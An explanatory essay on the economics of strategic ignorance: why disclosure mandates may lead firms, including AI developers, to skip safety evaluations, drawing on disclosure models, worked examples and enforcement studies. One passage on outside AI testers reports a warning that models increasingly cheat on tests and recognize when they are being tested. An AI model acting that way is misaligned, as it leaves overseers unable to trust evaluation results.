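# Strategic ignorance: why firms may avoid safety tests whose results they would have to disclose

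## Testing, knowing and disclosing: the background

Strategic ignorance is the choice not to acquire information because having it would bring duties, legal liability or lost sales. Economists and lawyers have studied it mainly in firms whose products may turn out to be dangerous, such as makers of drugs and chemicals, and the same question now arises for companies that develop artificial intelligence. These firms often know more about the dangers than their customers do, or could find out more cheaply, and governments have responded by requiring them to disclose. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) traces the practice in the United States to the Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906. A rule that makes a firm disclose whatever it knows can also give it a reason to learn less.

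Suppose a company has trained an AI model that might be able to give a novice real help in making a biological weapon. The law requires the company to publish whatever it learns about that ability, but does not require it to test for it. If the company runs a test and the result is reassuring, it can publish the result and win some trust. If the result is alarming, it must publish that too, and then deal with its customers, its regulators and perhaps a court. If it runs no test, it has nothing to publish and has broken no rule.

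The case is simplified, but people who work on AI policy have the same worry. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers report safety information to governments and experts. One obstacle they noted is that a legal obligation to disclose test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously. They raised this possibility in a single sentence and offered no evidence that it had happened.

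### How developers test AI models

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. Some evaluations are sets of questions with known answers. In others, testers give the model tools and a task, such as breaking into a practice computer network, and count how often it succeeds. In red-teaming, people try to provoke the model into harmful behavior.

Test results depend heavily on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do. They may train the model further on the task (fine-tuning), or wrap it in software that lets it use tools and work through many steps (scaffolding). A low score after little elicitation is hard to interpret, because the model may lack the ability or the testers may not have drawn it out. Kolt and colleagues therefore want developers to report both what they found when testing for biological dangers and how they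 tested, including the size and skills of the testing team and the details of fine-tuning and scaffolding.

Developers write and publish two kinds of document about their safety testing. A safety framework is a policy that states which dangers the developer tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first issued in September 2023, is an early example. A system card accompanies the release of a particular model and describes its tests and safeguards.

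The developer also runs most of the tests. Outside organizations such as METR and Apollo Research examine some models before release, but when Axios published *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* in July 2026, their access depended on companies choosing to let them in. Some testers told Axios that they now had days with a model instead of weeks. Researchers often had to share a single connection, with a cap on its use. Lawrence Chan, formerly a researcher at METR, blamed the short windows and limited access on the voluntary arrangement: "you have to stay on their good side." Chan also warned that models increasingly cheat on tests and recognize when they are being tested, which makes even a willing developer's results harder to interpret.

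### Four duties

Lawmakers who want information about a product's dangers can require a firm to test the product, keep records, inform a regulator or inform the public. People often group these duties together as "transparency", but a firm can have any one of them without the others.

A duty to test requires a firm to find out about a risk. It can be combined with a duty to tell a regulator. In an example from Dranove and Jin, American carmakers must measure the fuel economy of their cars and report the figures to the Environmental Protection Agency. The two duties can also be separate, as they are for clinical trials. The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 requires drug companies to post basic trial results, generally within a year of the trial's completion, but other rules determine whether a company must run the trial at all. *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules*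 (Dahm, González and Porteiro, 2018) uses this Act as its main example.

Record-keeping is the easiest of the four to overlook. If employees notice something worrying in a test and nobody writes it down, the firm has in some sense learned it, but a regulator who arrives a year later will struggle to show that. Kolt and colleagues treat documentation as a separate step from disclosure. In their scheme, developers report details of training runs only to government but share the results of risk assessments with other developers and independent experts as well, so a company could comply without telling the public anything.

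Economists use "mandatory disclosure" to mean a rule that a firm must reveal what it knows about a risk, whether the news is good or bad. Such a rule usually does not require the firm to find out more. Dye (2015) models this limit in *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*. In the model, a seller must disclose any estimate it has of its asset's value. If an investigator discovers after the sale that the seller withheld an estimate, the seller pays damages. The investigator never accuses a seller who had no estimate, so ignorance is a complete defense. Real courts, however, sometimes hold a firm responsible for what it should have known.

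Concealing a known risk is different from avoiding learning about it. In September 2004 the drug company Merck withdrew its arthritis painkiller Vioxx after a trial indicated that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes in people who took it for 18 months or more. Dahm and colleagues recount that it later emerged that Merck had failed to warn of the drug's dangers before the withdrawal. This was a case of concealment, because the company already had the information. Dranove and Jin give a hypothetical example of avoidance, in which a drug company that must disclose every finding about side effects might limit its studies of them. An inspector would find no hidden results from the studies the company chose not to do. Heavier fines for hiding results do not deter this conduct and may encourage it.

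### Why silence should not pay

According to an old argument, firms need no duty to disclose. The argument concerns voluntary disclosure, where a firm may stay silent about what it knows but may not lie, and it assumes verifiable evidence, which the firm can withhold but cannot fabricate. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, used the example of a diamond's weight, which anyone can check with a scale. A doctor's claim to be the best ulcer specialist in the world is different, since no third party could easily check it. An AI developer's score on a test that others can rerun is more like the diamond's weight, while a statement that its model is safe is more like the doctor's claim.

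In a simple example, five firms sell products with qualities of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Each firm can prove its quality at no cost, and buyers pay what they expect a product to be worth. If every firm is silent, buyers pay the average, 3, so the firm with quality 5 does better by disclosing. Buyers then know that the remaining products average 2.5, so the firm with quality 4 discloses too. The average of the rest drops to 2, and the firm with quality 3 discloses. That lowers the price of an undisclosed product to 1.5, so the firm with quality 2 also discloses. Only the firm with quality 1 stays silent, and buyers can infer its quality from its silence.

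Economists call this process unraveling. The word comes from Viscusi's *A Note on "Lemons" Markets with Quality Certification* (1978), which used labor market examples and described certification that "unravels from the top down." Grossman showed that the result holds even with a single seller. In his example, the seller offers a closed box that could hold up to 100 apples, and buyers know that the seller has counted them. If the label reads "at least six", there are six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. If there is no label, buyers should assume that the box is empty. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) similarly concluded that buyers expect whatever a salesman withholds to be unfavorable. On this reasoning, a costly disclosure mandate adds nothing to a law against lying.

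Markets seldom reach the full disclosure that the unraveling result predicts. Most restaurants, for example, do not post their hygiene grades unless they have to. Dranove and Jin list eight assumptions behind the result, including that disclosure costs nothing, that buyers draw the right inference from silence, and that sellers have complete information about their own products. If any one of these assumptions fails, unraveling can stop, but it does not have to. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) shows that firms may still disclose everything when disclosure is costly, for instance when very bad outcomes are common enough that being mistaken for a firm with such an outcome is worse than paying to disclose.

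*Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) directly tested the inference that buyers draw, using a laboratory game much like the example of the five firms. The 324 participants played as senders or receivers. A sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and either revealed it or said nothing, and a receiver then guessed the number. Senders earned more when the guess was high, and receivers earned more when it was accurate. About 95 percent of senders with a 4 or a 5 revealed it. Most of those with a 2 kept quiet, and this earned them more because receivers guessed too high when they heard nothing. Over 45 rounds, play reached the predicted outcome only when people switched roles at random and learned the true number after every round, a kind of feedback that buyers of an AI service or a house rarely get.

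### When the firm may not know

In that experiment, the receivers knew that the sender had seen the number, just as Grossman's buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. Without this knowledge, unraveling stops partway, even if everyone reasons perfectly and disclosure is free.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers are reluctant to release information such as earnings forecasts, which would move the share price without changing what the company goes on to earn. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, developed the answer. Sometimes a manager has no forecast and cannot prove it. Investors who hear nothing cannot tell whether the manager is ignorant or is withholding bad news, so they price the shares at an average over both possibilities. A manager whose forecast would bring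 a lower price than that does better to say nothing.

The cutoff below which an informed firm stays silent has an exact form. Write u for the chance that the firm is uninformed, m for the average value of all firms, F(t) for the share of firms worth less than t, and L(t) for the average value among those. The condition that Bertomeu and colleagues restate from Jung and Kwon then comes, with disclosure costs at zero and the terms rearranged, to

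t = [u × m + (1 − u) × F(t) × L(t)] / [u + (1 − u) × F(t)].

The left-hand side is the value of the firm that is indifferent between disclosing and staying silent, and the right-hand side is what buyers expect a silent firm to be worth.

If values are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the cutoff is t = 100 × √u / (1 + √u). When a quarter of firms are uninformed (u = 0.25), the cutoff is about 33. Out of every 100 firms, 25 are uninformed and worth 50 on average, 25 know they are worth less than 33 and stay silent, and 50 disclose. The firms that conceal their value are worth about 17 on average. Buyers can't tell them from the uninformed firms, so they pay about 33 when a firm is silent, which is the average across both groups. Concealing firms gain from this, while uninformed firms lose because buyers would pay 50 if they could be sure that the ignorance was real.

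Even slight doubt about whether firms are informed lets some of them hide what they know. If only one firm in 100 is uninformed, the cutoff is about 9, so ten firms in 100 are silent and nine of those ten are hiding something. If every firm is known to be informed, the cutoff falls to zero and the original result returns. It also returns if uninformed firms can prove that they are uninformed. Dahm and colleagues report their earlier finding that a voluntary database of clinical trial results can restore unraveling by letting a company show that it has no results to hide.

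A legal duty to disclose does not solve the problem, because a firm can break the duty and still pass for ignorant. In Dye's 2015 model, raising the damages for withholding makes the seller disclose less often over a wide range of cases. Buyers expect compensation if the seller turns out to have hidden something, so they will pay more for an asset sold without disclosure, which makes silence more attractive to the seller. This result depends on damages that go to the buyer and grow with the overpayment. A fine paid to the state would not raise the price in this way.

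A reader who finds nothing in a system card about a particular dangerous ability is in much the same position as Dye's investors. The developer may not have tested for the ability, may have tested and learned little, or may have withheld the result. A large difference is that managers in the models of Dye and of Jung and Kwon get information by chance, whereas an AI developer decides whether to get it when choosing which evaluations to run, and can take the disclosure rule into account.

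## How a duty to disclose lowers the value of testing

In *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (1985), Matthews and Postlewaite found, paradoxically, that "only if disclosure is mandatory will a seller not test and disclose." Testing is free for the sellers in their model, as Bar-Gill and Porat note in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* (2017), so a seller who doesn't test isn't trying to save money.

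Suppose a product is safe with probability 0.8, and the firm's profit is 100 times the probability that the public assigns to its being safe. The firm earns 100 if everyone knows the product is safe and nothing if everyone knows it is unsafe. A free test reveals whether the product is safe. Outsiders cannot see whether the firm has run the test, but the firm can prove the result if it wants to.

If disclosure is voluntary and buyers believe that no firm tests, a silent firm earns 80. A firm that tests anyway has an 80% chance of finding that its product is safe, in which case it publishes the result and earns 100. Otherwise it says nothing and still earns 80. Its average is 96, so testing pays. Buyers can work this out, and they infer that some silent firms are hiding bad results. A silent firm then earns less than 80, which gives the remaining firms a stronger reason to test. The process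 ends when every firm tests and buyers take silence to mean that the product is unsafe. A firm that had not tested would then earn nothing unless it could prove that it had no result.

Under mandatory disclosure, a firm that obeys the law can be silent only if it has no result, so buyers don't suspect a silent firm of hiding a bad one. They treat its product as average, and an untested firm earns 80 no matter how many other firms test. A firm that tests earns 100 eight times in ten and nothing otherwise, which also averages 80. It therefore gains nothing on average from a free test, and it is worse off if the test costs anything or if its managers dislike risk.

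Wong, Yang and Zhukov (2024), in *Optimal Disclosure Mandate in Supply Chains*, prove a version of this for a firm that can pay to look for evidence of social and environmental harm caused by its supplier. The firm's market value falls linearly with the harm that investors expect. The firm spends nothing on looking if it must disclose whatever it finds, but it always spends something if disclosure is voluntary and investors cannot see how hard it has looked.

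### What a test is worth to the firm

Most tests cost money, and some firms can test more cheaply than others. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) model these costs in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*. Each firm makes a different product, which does an unknown amount of harm, h, to the person who buys it. The firm can pay a cost, k, to learn h exactly. Consumers know how harm varies across products, but they cannot see h or k, or whether the firm has tested. They value the product differently, and each buys one unit if its value to them is at least the price plus the harm they expect. The firm sets the price and, in the basic version, pays nothing for the harm.

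Write π(h) for the firm's profit when consumers expect harm h, before the cost of any test. Profit falls as expected harm rises. Under mandatory disclosure, a firm that tests earns π(h) for whatever h it finds, and a firm that does not test earns π(E[h]), the profit at average harm. The private value of the test is the difference:

E[π(h)] − π(E[h]).

In this model the difference is always positive, because a firm that knows the harm can choose a better price. Suppose the firm tested and only adjusted its price to offset the result, charging less for a more harmful product and more for a safer one. The same number of people would buy and the average price would not change, so its average profit would be the same as without a test. The firm can earn more by choosing the most profitable price for each result. Firms therefore still have some reason to test under a duty to disclose, and those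 with low enough testing costs do.

Under voluntary disclosure, the key quantity is the harm that consumers expect from a silent firm, which I will write as s. A firm that finds h below s discloses it and earns π(h). A firm that finds anything worse stays silent and earns π(s), and so does a firm that never tested. The test is worth something only when the news is good, and its value is

∫ [π(h) − π(s)] f(h) dh, taken from h = 0 to h = s,

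where f(h) is the probability density of harm. The belief s has to match what firms actually do:

s = q × E[h] + (1 − q) × E[h | h ≥ s].

Here q is the share of silent firms that have not tested. It depends on how many firms test, which depends on the value of testing, which depends on s. In Jung and Kwon's cutoff, the share of ignorant managers is fixed in advance. Since some silent firms are hiding bad news, s is always higher than average harm.

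Polinsky and Shavell give two reasons why a test is worth more to a firm when disclosure is voluntary than when it is mandatory. The firm can withhold a bad result, so it earns more from testing than it would if it had to publish. If it does not test, it earns less than it would under mandatory disclosure, because consumers suspect it of hiding a bad result.

The example of the product that is safe with probability 0.8 shows both effects. Suppose half of all firms test. Out of 100 firms, 50 do not test, 40 test and announce that their product is safe, and 10 test and conceal that it is not. Of the 60 silent firms, 40 have safe products, so a silent firm's product is believed to be safe with probability 0.667, and the firm earns 66.7. A firm that tests earns 100 with probability 0.8 and 66.7 otherwise, or 93.3 on average. The test is therefore worth 93.3 − 66.7, about 26.7, compared with zero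 under mandatory disclosure. Half of that value comes from the option to conceal a bad result, which raises a tested firm's average earnings from 80 to 93.3. The other half comes from suspicion of silent firms, which lowers an untested firm's earnings from 80 to 66.7.

Buyers' suspicion of silence is a less dependable source of the test's value than the firm's ability to hide a bad result. In the laboratory game that Jin and colleagues ran, receivers were too generous toward silent senders. If buyers in the example ignored silence and still believed that a silent product was safe with probability 0.8, the test would still be worth 16, entirely because the firm could hide a bad result. Inattentive buyers therefore reduce the difference in the test's value between the two rules but don't eliminate it.

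Whether a firm can withhold a test result also depends on what the law lets it say when asked. Bar-Gill and Porat point out that a buyer can ask whether the seller investigated and got bad news. If the law requires a truthful answer, asking makes voluntary disclosure mandatory.

The value of testing under voluntary disclosure also depends on how much testing buyers expect. In the example, it rises from 16 when buyers think nobody tests to 80 when they think everybody does. If the test costs 30, either belief can prove correct. When buyers expect no testing, the test is worth less than it costs, so no firm runs it. When they expect every firm to test, skipping the test and staying silent would lose a firm more than the test costs, so every firm tests. Pavan and Tirole (2023), in *Exposure to the Unexpected, Duty of Disclosure, and Contract Design*, use the term "expectation conformity" for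 a similar tendency among parties who gather information before they write a contract. Mandatory disclosure removes this pressure to test. If profit is proportional to buyers' belief that the product is safe, the test is then worth zero whatever buyers expect.

### How the profit curve changes the answer

Under mandatory disclosure, testing has zero value to the firm because profit is assumed to rise linearly with belief, so good and bad news cancel out on average. If the relationship is not linear, they no longer cancel, and the same duty can give a firm a strong reason to test or to avoid testing.

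Suppose profit is 100 times the square of the public's belief that the product is safe. At a belief of 0.8, an untested product earns 64, while a tested one still earns either 100 or nothing and averages 80. The test is therefore worth 16 to the firm, even though it must publish a bad result. Now suppose profit is 100 if the public's belief is at least 0.6 and zero otherwise. The untested product then earns 100. Testing lowers the average to 80, so the firm would pay up to 20 to avoid the test.

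| Profit at belief b | Untested firm's profit under a mandate | Value of test, mandatory disclosure | Value of test, voluntary disclosure, half of firms testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × b | 80 | 0 | 26.7 |
| 100 × b² | 64 | 16 | 44.4 |
| 100 if b is at least 0.6, otherwise 0 | 100 | −20 | 0 |

A firm whose curve bends upward has more to gain from certainty than to lose. This can happen when trust raises both sales and price, so that each added bit of confidence is worth more than the last. It also helps if the firm can limit its losses after bad news by cutting the price or selling only to the customers who want the product most. Polinsky and Shavell's firms are in this position because they can reset their prices.

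The threshold describes a firm that already has the approval it needs, perhaps from a large customer, an insurer or a regulator. A good result adds nothing, since the firm is selling all it can, and a bad one could end the business. If the public instead thought the product had only a 0.5 chance of being safe, the untested firm would earn nothing, and a test would be worth 50. With a threshold of this kind, a duty to disclose therefore discourages testing most among firms that people already trust, while a newcomer that cannot sell without proof of safety will test anyway.

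Voluntary disclosure does not always give firms a reason to test either, because buyers' suspicion of silence affects testing only if it is strong enough to lose a silent firm its approval. In the threshold example, when half of firms test, silence implies a belief of 0.667. This is still above the 0.6 needed for approval, so a silent firm earns 100 whether or not it has tested. The belief would fall below 0.6 only if more than five in eight firms tested, and the test would then be worth 80.

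### Whether the lost testing matters

A mandate that reduces testing may still leave society better off. Joseph Farrell, in a 1986 book chapter, and Shavell, in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994), observed that firms have more reason to gather information when they do not have to disclose it. Polinsky and Shavell later proved that the extra testing can raise social welfare, even though the firms that do it hide their bad results. They defined social welfare as the value consumers get from products minus harm and the costs of production and testing.

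They prove it with two small examples. Nine in ten potential buyers value a product at 5, and the rest value it at 7. The harm is either 4 or 6, and production costs nothing. Testing costs 0.2 for half of firms and 1 for the rest. Profits and welfare are measured per potential buyer.

In the example that favors voluntary disclosure, the harm is 4 in a quarter of cases and 6 in the rest, so the average is 5.5. An untested firm can sell only to people who value the product at 7. Under mandatory disclosure, a test would add 0.175 to a firm's profit, which is less than the 0.2 it costs even a low-cost firm, so no firm tests and welfare is 0.15. Under voluntary disclosure, buyers suspect that a firm that discloses no result may be hiding a bad one, so they expect a harm of 5.71 from its product. This raises the value of a test to 0.218, and the low-cost firms test. Those that find a harm of 4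 announce it, people who value the product at 5 can then safely buy it, and welfare rises to 0.163. Firms that hide a harm of 6 do no damage by hiding it, because their only customers value the product at 7 and would be right to buy it even if they knew.

When the harm is 4 in four cases out of five, the ranking reverses, and welfare is 0.79 under mandatory disclosure and 0.70 under voluntary disclosure. The test is worth 0.22 to a firm under mandatory disclosure and 0.53 under voluntary disclosure. Both values lie between the two testing costs, 0.2 and 1, so the same half of firms test under either rule. Voluntary disclosure therefore only lets firms hide bad results. People who value the product at 5 buy it from a silent firm because they expect a harm of 4.67, but the actual harm may be 6.

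Which rule is better therefore depends on whether the freedom to stay silent leads firms to run tests they would otherwise skip, and on how badly silence misleads buyers. Voluntary disclosure also makes buyers too wary of firms that are honestly ignorant, so some buyers pass up products they should buy. Polinsky and Shavell could not find a simple condition that determines which rule is better. They also note that a government able to perfectly regulate how much firms find out could require disclosure without losing any testing.

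A disclosure mandate is likely to leave too little testing because a firm that charges everyone the same price cannot collect the whole benefit that information brings to its customers. Suppose demand is linear, with price a − b × Q, where Q is the number of units sold, and each unit costs c to make. When consumers know that the harm is h, the firm's profit is (a − c − h)² / 4b. The benefit to society, if everyone who should buy the product does so, is (a − c − h)² / 2b. The average gain over selling the product untested is the variance of h divided by 4b for the firm and by 2b for society. Under mandatory disclosure, the private value of a test is therefore exactly half its social value. A test worth 100 to society is worth only 50 to the firm, so the firm will not run it if it costs 60.

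The firm's gain from testing is half of society's when demand is linear, but it can be a larger share with other kinds of demand. In the example where the harm is usually 4, the test is worth 0.22 to the firm and 0.18 to society. The firm gains more because knowing the harm lets it take more money from the customers who want the product most, and this transfer creates no value for society. Firms would therefore run a test that costs 0.2 even under a disclosure mandate, although the test costs more than it is worth to society.

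### Too much testing

Shavell had earlier reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. In his model, voluntary disclosure leads to too much investment in information, and mandatory disclosure is the better rule for sellers. He distinguishes information that can raise the value of something from foreknowledge, which only changes who gets the money.

The worked example can illustrate foreknowledge if we suppose that people will use the product whatever the test shows, so the result affects only the price. With profit proportional to belief and half of firms testing, firms that test earn 93.3 and those that don't test earn 66.7. The average is still 80, the same as if nobody tested. The tests move money from one group of firms to the other, and firms as a whole lose what the tests cost. In this case, a disclosure mandate that ends all testing does no harm. It does cause harm if a bad result would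 have led someone to repair the product or stop using it.

Informing buyers about quality can make them worse off. Matthews and Postlewaite consider quality that a firm can discover only after it has decided how much to produce. When buyers know the quality, they pay more for good products and have less money left over. If money is worth more to people when the product they own is good, buyers and firms may both prefer that nobody knows the quality. The reverse holds if money is worth more when the product is bad. This result assumes that changes in people's wealth have little effect on what they buy. Without that assumption, buyers and firms can disagree about whether it is better for the quality to be known.

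In Shavell's model, sellers who must disclose their test results test the right amount, even when the information is useful. Bar-Gill and Porat explain that Shavell gives the seller all the bargaining power, so the seller captures the full value of whatever the test reveals. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, the firm charges a single price to many different customers, so it usually captures only part of that value. This difference is the main reason the two models give different results for a disclosure mandate.

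Schweizer (2013), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information as a Hold-up Problem*, lets that share vary. Two parties negotiate, and one of them can first pay to become informed. Under mandatory disclosure, they bargain with the same information and split the gains in fixed proportions. If the party who paid for the information gets 40 percent of the gains, that party receives 40 percent of the information's social value. The incentive to become informed is therefore right only for a party that gets all the gains, and too weak for any other.

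A duty to disclose may not always reduce testing. *Incentives to Acquire Information under Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure* (Schweizer, 2017) finds that when the information concerns the investigating party's own costs or benefits, voluntary disclosure leads to more investigation than a mandate, though still less than the ideal. But when the information directly benefits only the other party, voluntary disclosure leads to less investigation than a mandate. A seller's test for dangers that threaten only the buyer seems to fit the second case. The result concerns two parties who negotiate with each other, so it applies more to a supplier dealing with one large customer than to a firm that posts a price for the public.

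Polinsky and Shavell's model assumes that the harm falls on the people who buy the product, who pay less when they expect it. Someone who uses an AI model to write software may care little whether the same model could help a stranger build a weapon. If customers ignore a danger, the firm loses no sales by publishing a bad result or by publishing nothing, so voluntary disclosure gives it no reason to test. The pressure to test has to come from investors, regulators or courts instead. A duty to disclose can then discourage testing if publishing a bad result brings in a regulator who would otherwise have stayed away.

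The model also assumes that each firm sells a different product, so one firm's disclosure doesn't affect another's sales. When rivals sell similar products, a firm that discloses a danger may also inform its competitors' customers. Schulte and Friehe (2025), in *Disclosure depends on who listens*, study the disclosure of harm to competitors as well as consumers.

### Firms that already have a suspicion

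The argument so far assumes that an untested firm knows no more than the public. Real firms usually have some idea of what a test would show, from earlier products or from complaints. Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge that this weakens the protection a disclosure mandate gives to firms that stay silent. If the firms that expect worse results are the ones that choose not to test, consumers will expect an untested product to be worse than average, even though the firm has no result to hide.

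Wong and colleagues consider the extreme case, in which the firm already knows how much harm its supplier does but cannot prove it without an investigation. If outsiders cannot see how much the firm spends on investigating, a duty to disclose the evidence makes no difference, because a firm that knows what it will find looks for evidence only when it wants to publish it. If the firm must disclose both its spending and its evidence, investors can infer the full extent of the harm from the spending, because firms with little to fear from the evidence spend more on finding it. The best policy for an informed firm is to require both kinds of disclosure, whereas for an uninformed firm it was to require neither.

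Most firms fall somewhere between these cases. Bar-Gill and Porat describe a homeowner who has lived in a house for ten years and suspects that there is water under it. If a surveyor found water, the damage could be repaired and further damage prevented. Under a duty to disclose, owners with strong suspicions avoid hiring a surveyor, so that buyers will mistake their houses for better ones. Owners of sound houses hire one to set themselves apart, although testing is least useful there because nothing needs repair. The duty therefore discourages testing in the houses where it would do the most good.

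Removing the mandate does not help in the simplest version of this example. Owners who found water would keep quiet, the buyer would not know to make the repair, and the money spent on surveyors would be wasted. Voluntary disclosure becomes more attractive if the owner can make the repair before selling, because more owners investigate when they may keep the results to themselves, and some who find water will fix it. Voluntary disclosure can also do better than a mandate if buyers respond to silence by treating the whole house as damaged and repairing it themselves.

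### Other reasons to test

As the homeowner's repair suggests, all of these models are open to the objection that firms also use test results to fix a design, set a price or decide whether to continue with a product. In the threshold example, disclosure made a test worth −20 to the firm. If the same test would save the firm 50 by catching a fault early, and costs 10 to run, the firm gains 20 overall and will run it. Firms are most likely to avoid tests whose results help other people more than they help the firm.

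Customers can also use test results. A patient who knows that a drug causes side effects when taken on an empty stomach can take it with food. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that if customers could protect themselves in this way, firms would have an added reason to test and disclose. But firms would still hide sufficiently bad news, and a test would still be worth more to them under voluntary disclosure than under a duty to disclose.

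*Managing Supplier Social and Environmental Impacts with Voluntary Versus Mandatory Disclosure* (Kalkanci and Plambeck, 2020) models a manager who wants to maximize a company's market value and can pay to learn about a supplier's carbon emissions, safety violations or other harms. The company may have to bear costs from these harms later, and it cannot reduce them without learning about them first. Even so, a duty to disclose makes the manager less willing to learn. Under conditions that Kalkanci and Plambeck consider plausible, the supplier does more harm than it would without the duty. The duty can reduce harm only if the company's future costs from the harm are moderately high.

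In their model, the same mandate always raises the company's market value, so investors could welcome a rule that leaves suppliers dirtier or more dangerous. The mandate may also lead companies that share a supplier to start cooperating, but the expected harm from the supplier can still go up.

In an interview for Calvert's *The Costs and Benefits of Supply Chain Transparency* (2020), Kalkanci advised policymakers that "mandatory disclosure by itself is not effective" and needs to be combined with an adequate prospect of penalties for the harm itself. Such penalties give a company a reason to find and fix problems regardless of what it must publish. Plambeck added that learning often pays for itself, as when a company measures its greenhouse gas emissions and discovers that it is wasting energy.

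A company can also create this problem without any law by publicly pledging, before it investigates, to publish whatever it finds. Calvert reports that Plambeck counts such a pledge as mandatory disclosure. By the same logic, an AI developer that promised to publish every evaluation result, but not to run any particular evaluation, would have a reason to run fewer.

Kalkanci and Plambeck's conclusion that companies avoid measuring harm comes from a model, not from records of what companies did. An earlier paper by Kalkanci, Ang and Plambeck supports the argument with consumer choice experiments, according to Wong and colleagues, but experiments on consumers cannot show that managers have cut back on measurement. In a 2013 KPMG survey of 335 manufacturing executives that Wong and colleagues cite, 49 percent admitted to limited knowledge of their supply chain beyond their direct suppliers.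 Their companies may be avoiding bad news, but cost may also explain much of this ignorance. When American law began to require companies to audit their supply chains for minerals that finance armed conflict, the Securities and Exchange Commission said that the work could cost firms up to $4 billion, as Calvert notes.

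## When outsiders cannot see whether or how a firm tested

The comparison of voluntary and mandatory disclosure assumed that firms obey a duty to disclose. But a firm with a bad result has a strong incentive to hide it if outsiders can't distinguish it from a firm that never tested. Since a firm can rarely prove that it has no result, an unenforced mandate works like voluntary disclosure.

### Inspections and fines

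Dahm and colleagues model what happens when an agency tries to tell concealing firms from ignorant ones. A firm sells a product that is either safe or harmful, and it can pay for a test. A positive result proves the product is safe, a negative one proves it is harmful, and an inconclusive one shows nothing. The law requires the firm to disclose what it finds, but the firm can hide a negative result. If the firm discloses nothing, the agency inspects the product. The inspection detects a harmful product with some probability and, when it does, also uncovers the firm's test result. The agency then announces the danger and fines the firm if it knew the product was harmful.

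A firm that discloses a negative result earns nothing. If it hides the result, it pays the fine when the inspection succeeds and earns a silent firm's profit when the inspection finds nothing. Write ρ for the probability of detection, F for the fine, and π(b) for the profit when buyers assign probability b to the product's being safe. The firm discloses if

ρ × F ≥ (1 − ρ) × π(b).

A firm's profit from concealing a result depends on how often the agency inspects, because inspections change b. Buyers lower b because some silent firms are hiding bad results, which Dahm and colleagues call the skepticism effect. Buyers raise b when an inspection finds nothing, and raise it more when the inspection is more thorough (the confidence effect). Enforcement also makes testing less attractive (the disincentive effect), because a firm that skips the test benefits from buyers' confidence, while a firm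 that tests and hides the result risks a fine.

The product from the earlier examples, which is safe with probability 0.8 and earns 100 × b, illustrates all three. Suppose a test is conclusive half the time and buyers expect the firm to run it.

| Enforcement | What the firm does with a negative result | Buyers' belief if neither firm nor agency reports anything | Value of the test to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
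| No inspections | Hides it | 0.667 | 13.3 |
| Half of harmful products detected, fine of 50 | Hides it | 0.8 | 5.5 |
| Half of harmful products detected, fine of 100 | Discloses it | 0.889 | 0 |

Skepticism alone lowers buyers' belief from 0.8 to 0.667. With the fine of 50, the firm still hides bad results, but inspections bring the belief back up to 0.8 and the value of testing falls by 7.8. About two-thirds of that fall comes from buyers' greater confidence and the rest from the risk of the fine. The fine of 100 makes the firm honest, but the firm then gains nothing from testing. Some testing would still occur if the profit curve bent upward.

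More inspections can make hiding more attractive. In one of Dahm and colleagues' examples, profit rises with the cube of b and the product has only a 0.2 chance of being safe. Raising the detection probability from 0.5 to 0.8 raises the fine needed for full disclosure from 3.7 to 4.3 percent of what a proven safe product earns. Profit rises so steeply with belief that a concealing firm gains more from the added confidence than it loses from the added risk of detection.

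Since Gary Becker's work in 1968, economists of law enforcement have usually advised setting the highest possible fine and inspecting rarely to save money. Dahm and colleagues construct an example in which this is a mistake. One policy covers two markets. In both, the product has a 0.4 chance of being safe and tests are free. The first market has a bold customer who buys if that chance is at least 0.44 and a cautious one who needs 0.64. The only customer in the second market needs 0.51.

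With a fine of 990 and a detection probability of 0.34, an inspection that finds nothing raises the belief in the first market to 0.5. The bold customer buys unless bad news comes out, and the other two wait for proof of safety, so both firms have a reason to test. The second firm hides its bad results, but this does no harm because its customer never buys without proof. Total welfare is 1,227. If the regulator tightens the policy slightly, to a fine of 1,000 and a detection probability of 0.36, the second firm starts disclosing bad results, and its customer becomes willing to buy when it reports none. The firm then gains nothing from testing and stops, so some harmful products reach the customer and welfare drops to 933.

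The regulator could instead follow Becker's logic and set a fine above 5,000 with a detection probability of only 0.09. Both firms then test and disclose everything. But the inspections are too rare to reassure the bold customer, who no longer buys without proof, and welfare is 1,161 even though the regulator spends less. The high fine lowers welfare here because it replaces inspections, which protect and inform buyers as a fine cannot. A high fine combined with frequent inspections would change nothing in the first market, where an honest firm never pays it. Dahm and colleagues also report that enforcement often improved welfare in the examples they tried.

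Enforcement has similar side effects in other models. Dye (2017), in *Optimal Disclosure When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, found that a seller who is more likely to be caught withholding an estimate discloses less often. *Enforcement and disclosure* (Franke and Simons, 2023) models a rule under which only firms worth less than a set threshold must disclose. Stronger enforcement makes more of these firms comply, which raises the average value of the firms that stay silent and the price investors pay for them. Fewer high-value firms then disclose voluntarily, and the total number of firms that disclose falls. Market prices still become more accurate on average. In this model, raising the probability of detection also secures compliance more efficiently than raising the penalty.

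A regulator can also encourage disclosure by making its own test hard to predict. *Optimal Testing in Disclosure Games* (Lichtig and Mass, 2024) studies a reader, such as a regulator, who can run only a limited test, for example one that gives just a pass or a fail. If the pass mark is fixed, a firm that knows it is slightly above the mark can safely stay silent. The reader does better by choosing the mark at random from a middle range, so that a firm with a middling result discloses it rather than risk a fail.

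### When the existence of a test is public

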